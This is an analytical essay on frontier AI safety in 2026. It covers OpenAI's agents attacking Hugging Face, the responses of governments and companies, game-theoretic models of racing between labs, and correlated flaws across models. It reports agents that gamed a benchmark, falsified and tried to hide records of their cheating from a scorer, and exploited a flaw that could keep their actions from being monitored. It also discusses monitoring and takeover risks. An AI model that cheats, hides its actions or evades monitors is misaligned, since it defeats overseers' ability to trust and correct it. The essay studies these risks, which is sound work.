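A short pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to remove the cause of the failure. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. The Next Web adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. That would explain why they were inclined to cheat, and weak isolation and poor monitoring let them get as far as they did.

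OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) promises tighter network access, confinement of agents, closer monitoring of their reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. It also promises changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment audits. The report states that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, so the company already had a way to catch this failure but had not used it on its own tests.

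The security work moved faster than the alignment work. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI barred internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Testing with agents is a good example of using current systems to make the next ones safer. Kai Chen, who runs alignment research at OpenAI, said that the company could not solve the alignment problems overnight and had been following some of them for a very long time.

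*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, complains that OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly prosaic. That seems a little unfair, since OpenAI's plan has a whole part on alignment, but the plan only says what OpenAI intends to do. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's remedies, which were outside the scope of their investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers making such an assessment would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, then ask whether the planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

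On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities inside OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

Another commenter under Shlegeris's post imagined a company that patches a self-driving car until it behaves reasonably most of the time. The car ends up with 1,001 separate fixes, such as a slight built-in preference for looking at street signs, and none of them helps anyone align a different AI. OpenAI's defence of its earlier record has a similar weakness. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed (cases where a model earns its reward in a way the trainers never intended), but the objection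 to Shlegeris was about the ones it has not observed.

### What governments did

Apart from one bill, the US federal government responded to the incidents more slowly than the companies did. The table shows the number of days since OpenAI's admission on 21 July.

| Federal response | Days after 21 July | What it asks for | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | Power for Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown | None, still in committee |
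| White House accord | 70 | Internal and external auditors to assess safety | None, voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | 75 | Recommendations to the president within 120 days | Advisory |
| Demand for incident reports | About 80 | Prompt reporting and repair of harm | No stated penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas | 85 | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Courts can enforce them |
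| SAFE AI Act | About 135 | Safety standards and government evaluators inside companies | None, a discussion draft |

The quickest response to the July attack was a bill that probably would not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a structured test, and OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible.

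The accord, which President Trump signed with six technology executives on 29 September, relies on the companies to police themselves. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord's principles "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, followed five days later. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the task force declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional", but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

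Most of these measures deal with harm after it has happened. Clayton wants companies to promptly report harm to the government, help the victims and take responsibility for what their products do, but he does not want to hold developers back. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, which he considers vital to American interests. Outside auditors could do more to address the causes, but only if they can examine how a company trains its models and can report that a fix has not worked.

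The FTC's subpoenas have legal force, but they are weak evidence that the Hugging Face attack made the government act. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The agency is investigating possible breaches of consumer protection law and also wants documents about privacy. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas, also under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

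Some binding rules already existed. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's law took effect six months before the attack, so politicians do not always need a dramatic failure to legislate.

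The word "voluntary" may also understate the federal government's control. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Such informal pressure can work quickly, but a president can also drop it quickly.

### Public alarm and the time it takes to legislate

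Public opinion moved further than federal law. In a poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

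That question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, but someone who dislikes a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view about rogue agents. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from early December, links part of the urgency in Washington to hearings about whether powerful Nvidia chips could reach China.

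Still, Congress began to take up the subject, as Shlegeris would have predicted. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to help write legislation and assess the causes of incidents when they happen.

The newer bills are also better targeted than the July one. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models before companies use them, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three serious frontier AI bills, and the only one with bipartisan support.

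The bill's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At the current rate, the best models would have gained another 21 points on the Epoch index by then, so the measures would take effect in very different conditions from those the bill was written for.

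In 2022, a commenter on Shlegeris's post raised a similar worry. If safety research takes a year longer than takeoff, it will finish too late however slow takeoff is. Adding researchers cannot always speed up the work, and some correct ideas, such as plate tectonics, took decades to be accepted. Alarm over AI agents spread much faster, but agreement about what to do has been slower, and a president who opposes limits can veto a bill even if most of Congress supports it.

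### How well the two predictions have held up

Shlegeris has been right that early failures would draw attention. Misaligned behaviour became a serious problem for AI companies and a subject of national politics while the systems responsible were still too weak to take over. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, without a payment dispute or lawsuit forcing it to. Companies that once treated misalignment as a research topic now have to explain it to Congress and to the owners of the systems their models have attacked.

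The commenter's prediction has done less well on one point, because training had not taught these agents to hide their plans from people, and Wijk and colleagues could read them discussing how to cheat. But the agents did try to hide the cheating from the benchmark's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting an answer in an unintended way. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with that record, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This is the commenter's mechanism on a small scale, since the agents expected a penalty for visible cheating and tried to hide it.

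The closer monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the attack could have the same effect. Better monitoring should expose more problems if a company uses its monitors only to decide when to stop and investigate. But if the company also trains models until the monitors stop flagging problems, it may end up with models whose faults the monitors miss.

The evidence on remedies slightly supports the commenter's view. The companies were quickest to change containment and monitoring, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the company's alignment work has removed the tendency to cheat. But five months is a short time to change how a company trains its models, so the evidence could look different by mid-2027.

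### Why a more capable system might get a different response

The record includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot show how many failures stayed hidden or whether that number is rising.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the July attack may have been the last warning this clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and could easily have tried harder if they had been focused on fooling human investigators. Later groups of agents might hide their actions better, and companies might conceal the problem without fixing it.

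She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That earlier cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. This was her impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. In late August, she made the more specific forecast that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a covert operation running inside an AI company. That period ends in February 2027, so the forecast is still open.

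The response also depends on how severe the harm is. In the 2026 incidents, companies lost time and money and were embarrassed, but there was no disaster. The mild response to those incidents does not show that worse harm would also get a mild response. An attack that shut down a hospital might lead governments to adopt binding rules within days, with support from politicians who now oppose such rules.

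It could also come at a time when stopping is much harder. OpenAI was able to pause training for 11 days in September because its customers kept using the models it had already released. If companies and government agencies later depend on a system for most of their daily work, switching it off could do serious damage, and the people deciding whether to switch it off might be relying on it for advice.

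## How close rivals change what developers spend on safety

A company that pauses to fix its models gives its rivals time to catch up. Leading models usually stay ahead for only a few weeks, so even a short pause can lose a company its lead. Developers need time to learn from each failure, so if close competition makes them less careful, it could cancel much of the safety benefit of small capability gains.

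### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and the other teams get no second chance.

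A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *D*. It would then have a successful AI with probability *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower has no reason to cut its safety and overtake as long as

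*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.8 and still win, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. The follower could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.4, but its expected payoff would then be 0.4, the same as if it let the leader win (0.8 × 0.5). If the lead is only 0.1, the same team still wins, but its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

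A lead of 0.1 here is one that a rival could close by lowering its safety level by 0.1. Nobody has measured how many months that lead represents, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size in the real industry.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The values in the table come from their formulas, with *e* = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1.

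| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the bottom row, more teams increase the risk because the best two tend to be closer together. In the top row, each of two teams already has an even chance of winning, so it has a lot to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance, so it has less to lose.

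Adding teams can reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability and the maximum capability is 5 instead of 1, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. In that case, a capable team sees no need to take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that development is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team without that information has to choose its precautions for the average case. This is a concern for today's industry, because companies can see from public rankings roughly where the others stand. But the result comes from a model in which each team decides once and never sees how the others respond.

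### Whether losing matters less when gains are small

The formula depends on the ratio of the leader's advantage, *D*, to how much a company minds losing, *e*. Close competition necessarily lowers *D*, but *e* may fall too. If each capability gain is small, the company that comes second may still have a nearly equal system a few weeks later, so it may not mind losing very much. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while *D* stays at 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 80% to zero.

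So the two assumptions can have opposite effects on safety spending. The record so far suggests a fairly low *e*, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost the lead without losing their customers. But companies act on what they expect to gain by winning. If they think the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, *e* is high whether or not they are right, even though today's gaps are small.

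Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that safety precautions only slow a team down. One reader of the paper, on LessWrong's *AI arms race* page, suggested that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. This would set a minimum level of safety. Suppose precautions up to a level of 0.3 don't slow a team down, because no customer would use a system without them. A follower then gains nothing by going below 0.3, so a leader who is 0.1 ahead can always take precautions up to 0.4 without falling behind. With *e* = 0.5, this lowers the risk in the close race from 80% to 60%.

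How reassuring this is depends on which precautions customers pay for. They will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether a model would behave differently if it could take over, because they would see no difference in the product.

### Models in which rivals respond to each other

Real companies can watch and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to maximum speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate between those two extremes. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

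In the simplest case, the disaster risk is constant once capability passes the safety threshold. Suppose two firms racing side by side would each see profits grow 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If the firms kept pace with safety research instead, their profits would grow 5% a year. They would do better to hold back together if racing carried a disaster rate above 5% a year, because holding back would reduce their growth by only 5 percentage points.

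Holding back together is still hard if each firm would gain by getting ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that selfish firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even research that moves almost as fast as the firms can does not rule out a race.

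In this model, knowing a rival's capabilities improves safety. A firm that can hide a new system for some time before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding with that rival. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite because their teams could not respond to each other's moves. Companies that release new systems every few months are closer to the later model, in which rivals can react, so secret systems such as Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are probably a bigger danger than public rankings.

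The result holds only if both firms agree on how large the risk is. If one thinks the chance of disaster is 1% a year and the other thinks it is 20%, the first has no selfish reason to wait, whatever the second does.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the chance of doom rises. They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms than that, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Racing at a negative expected value might still be reasonable for a firm that expects a rival to build the dangerous system anyway.

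### Gan's estimate of the cost of competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. In Gan's model, three laboratories enter a takeoff together, and each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A disaster at any of them destroys what all three have built. The table gives some of the outcomes.

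| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A laboratory will accept a one-month delay only if the extra month makes the world sufficiently safer, which Gan measures as a cut in the total hazard of the takeoff. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which only makes up for getting the benefits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from the laboratory counting only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and 7.5 come from its fear of losing the commercial prize to a rival.

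These figures are limited evidence about the real world because they depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how strong the motive to race would have to be under those conditions, but not whether companies have that motive. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

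The common rule is also close to a halt, since each laboratory uses only 0.06% of its computing power for capability research. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by no more than a year, the best version raises that share to 7.7% and still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Gan then considers one laboratory slowing down alone. When it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction expected if every laboratory followed the rule. Raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25% instead lowers the chance slightly further, to 54%, but the laboratories respond by racing harder.

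That last response is probably too strong. Gan's laboratories earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so they lose no income by moving computing power from customers to research. Real companies depend on income from customers, so Anthropic or OpenAI would have to give up sales to race harder, unless investors paid for the extra research.

In Gan's model, if laboratories publish every discovery immediately, they slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to, because none of them can get ahead. The race disappears even though their capabilities are equal, whereas in the older model a lead of zero means no safety at all.

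The effect of close rivals on safety spending depends on why they are close. A company gains nothing from a sprint if discoveries spread immediately, but could win everything if several equally strong companies keep their discoveries secret. In 2026, the industry is somewhere in between, with lags of weeks or months, and the biggest companies keep most of their methods private. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the results, and Gan's model includes neither group.

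### Competing to be safer

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press, and he expects rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

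This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. Few people have the technical skills to build frontier models, and many of those who do care about safety. In the race model, a precaution that attracts better engineers increases a team's capability as well as its safety, so the team gives up less speed than the formula assumes, and may give up none.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying in the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running both races at once and induces its rivals to do the same. He thinks this is a poor exchange because he considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can raise its rivals' safety standards from second place, which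 Amodei concedes.

The race to the top should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can easily copy. It should work worst for slowing down, because a rival gains by not slowing down too. In Gan's work, a single laboratory that restrains itself in this way also achieves only about a quarter of the benefit.

### The case for racing

Someone who accepts that racing is dangerous may still think that losing is worse. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view behind such statements before they attack it. It has four assumptions:

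- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing already or probably will.

Supporters add that the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases, are worth having early. They also argue that slowing down does little for alignment, because researchers need advanced models both to study and to help with the research. If both points hold, a country that waits delays substantial benefits for little extra safety.

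On this view, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, listing country A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs don't include the danger of the race itself. Suppose that any race, even by one country, carries a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 to A, down from 4 and below the 3 it gets if both hold back. But if B races, A still does better by racing (1.4) than by holding back (0). The dilemma becomes a problem of trust, in which each country wants to hold back if it can be confident that the other will, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. With these payoffs,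 the change happens once the chance of disaster exceeds 25%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to, and they note that a country's behaviour affects its opponent's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the standard picture. It traces that picture to Aschenbrenner, who called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

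Some of the proposed risks of a race to AGI follow directly from the racers' own assumptions. If AGI gives its owner the power to dominate everyone else, a country that is about to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. The danger to a country that appears to be winning therefore grows with the power AGI is expected to give. Other proposed risks include AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the system, and a series of disruptions that comes too fast for societies to absorb.

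They also question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Close competition strengthens this doubt. If the loser will have a comparable system four months later, the winner accepts a higher risk of catastrophe for a four-month lead. That risk is not worth taking unless AI research speeds up enough in those months to make the lead permanent. The best argument for racing therefore depends on a large or accelerating gain, and people who expect small gains and several close rivals should find it much weaker.

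The weakest part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case concerns how a rival would behave. They did not think countries were racing to AGI in 2025, and they define racing strictly, as development driven mainly by the wish to get there first. A government that is only partly convinced that getting there first matters may still refuse to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when slowing down came up in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

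### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their safety promises depend on competition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. In earlier versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

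A safety promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead is almost the leader's rule from the race model, in which the precautions a company can take depend on how far ahead it is. It is fair to reason that if one of several evenly matched companies pauses, the others will move ahead. But all of them can reason this way, and then none will pause, however dangerous the next model looks. When leads last only weeks, the promise will seldom apply to anyone.

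OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that they will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

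OpenAI's version has an advantage over the other two. If two companies both promise to stay safer than any rival whose conduct they cite, they cannot use each other as an excuse to keep cutting safety measures. A third company without such a promise could still lead them to lower their safety to just above its own level. OpenAI's rule is also triggered by a release, which outsiders can check. Under a rule based on a company's lead, a company that wants to carry on can always decide that its lead is too small.

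### The proposal to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

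He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies spent it on alignment. On this version of the gradualist argument, small gains help only if developers have time between them.

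Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check its training and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and said that some forms of the second would need government support.

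Rivals responded quickly, but mostly to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Alberto writes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

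None of this was an agreement to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* does not treat Altman's reply or Musk's as a full endorsement of the plan. Musk's suggestion could even make a race harder to stop, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find restraint hardest to sustain when they keep advancing in private while releasing less.

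OpenAI's promise on evaluators is still a fair example of a race to the top. It also shows the limits of such a race, because letting in evaluators slows a company down only a little. Evaluators may be more valuable later, if they can confirm to each company that the others have slowed down. To do that, they would have to be free to report what they find. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a proposal that would let them publish independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

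Support also came from outside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI. The emphasis on tools is sensible because no government can enforce a limit on progress it cannot measure. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who think government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

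### What Anthropic did alone

At the end of November, Anthropic went further than its competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of capabilities teams.

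Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. On the Epoch index, six weeks of progress would use up about a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 had set its record earlier that month. That fits the race model, in which a leading company can take more care, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if it were in third place.

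The delay is also evidence about whether safety only hurts a developer financially. Anthropic had gone public in November, and a listed company might expect investors to punish it for slowing down. The Straits Times reports that the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster.

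Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it may use the model for safety work but not to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to keep AI research from speeding itself up faster than people can follow. This has become more urgent, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the wait.

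The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a voluntary wait of 14 days per model generation is hopelessly short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) uses the working assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The voluntary waits would then add up to a delay of at most 84 days, and probably less, because older models can continue the research during each wait. The legally required wait that Amodei wants would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, about the lower end of the year or two he hopes to gain. The legal proposal therefore fits Amodei's own argument, while the voluntary wait is far too short for it. Häggström would reject both because he wants development to stop.

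### Why a common slowdown is hard to arrange

Diario TI reports that Amodei thinks self-regulation fails because a single company that ignores it can endanger the public, and that he wants compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. The law he outlines would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he does not say what the thresholds should be. The White House accord does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model developers have as much reason to race as before.

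An agreement between competing companies to delay their products looks much like a cartel, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei has suggested narrow exemptions for cooperation on safety. Gan would also distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but accepts that an exemption could do harm.

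There is a real risk that incumbents would write safety rules that shut out their competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a company that makes AI video tools, raises this objection to rules for frontier laboratories. He also thinks Amodei has written pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. Amodei proposes limiting the rules to frontier companies, which spares smaller firms the cost of complying but does not stop the frontier companies from shaping rules that they expect to live under for years.

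Competition with China limits how long any American slowdown could last. *The Indian Express* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restrictions on chips and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. China's *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

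If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would catch up once American companies had delayed frontier development by the length of their lead. Epoch's estimates put that lead at roughly four to seven months, and Amodei puts it at six to twelve. Only the top of Amodei's range reaches the year or two of delay he wants. A slowdown might last longer if Chinese companies learn so much from American models that they would slow down too, or if chip restrictions widen the lead first. Otherwise, a longer delay depends on an agreement with China.

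## Whether several advanced systems add to the danger or check one another

Racing can make each developer less careful, but the number of developers would matter even if it didn't. Five companies with comparable systems have five chances to release a dangerously misaligned one, although the other four systems might then help people stop it.

### The chance that at least one system is misaligned

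Suppose that each of *N* systems has a chance *p* of being dangerously misaligned, and that whether one goes wrong has no bearing on whether another does. Then

chance of at least one misaligned system = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 10%, the chance that at least one system is flawed is 41% for five systems and 65% for ten. If all five would have the same flaw or none would, the chance stays at 10%, but if the flaw occurs, no sound system is left to resist. The table adds a middle case, in which half of each system's risk comes from a flaw that all five would share.

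| Source of each system's 10% risk | At least one of five misaligned | Three or more misaligned | All five misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own flaws | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Half its own, half shared | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| A shared flaw | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A single developer would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Five independent developers would raise that risk to 41% if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but lower it to 0.9% if a majority of sound systems can always contain the bad ones. We can therefore infer very little from the number of developers until we know what one bad system can do among its peers and how independent the systems are.

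*N* here counts separately developed systems. A million copies of one model count as one system, because a flaw in the model is present in all of them.

### Shared methods and shared flaws

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems deployed during it are similar, especially in how well aligned they are, and heterogeneous if they differ. He expects a fairly homogeneous takeoff even if progress is slow and many organisations take part. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will license an existing model. Those that train their own will probably copy a design that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which may inherit the earlier generation's alignment, good or bad.

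If he is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time, so people cannot count on the aligned ones to fight the misaligned ones. The alignment of the first advanced system would then matter about as much as it does in the older scenario with a single project.

One critic accepted that the algorithms would be alike but said that companies fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, and he thought alignment would depend a good deal on that later training. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do all the jobs, fine-tuning mostly shows it which job the user wants and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the question.

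The incidents of 2026 fit Hubinger's expectation fairly well. Within weeks of one another, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. These fierce competitors had trained similar faults into their models at about the same time.

Researchers have measured shared mistakes more precisely than shared aims. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using another measure of similarity. If the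 trend continues, the best systems from close competitors will be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

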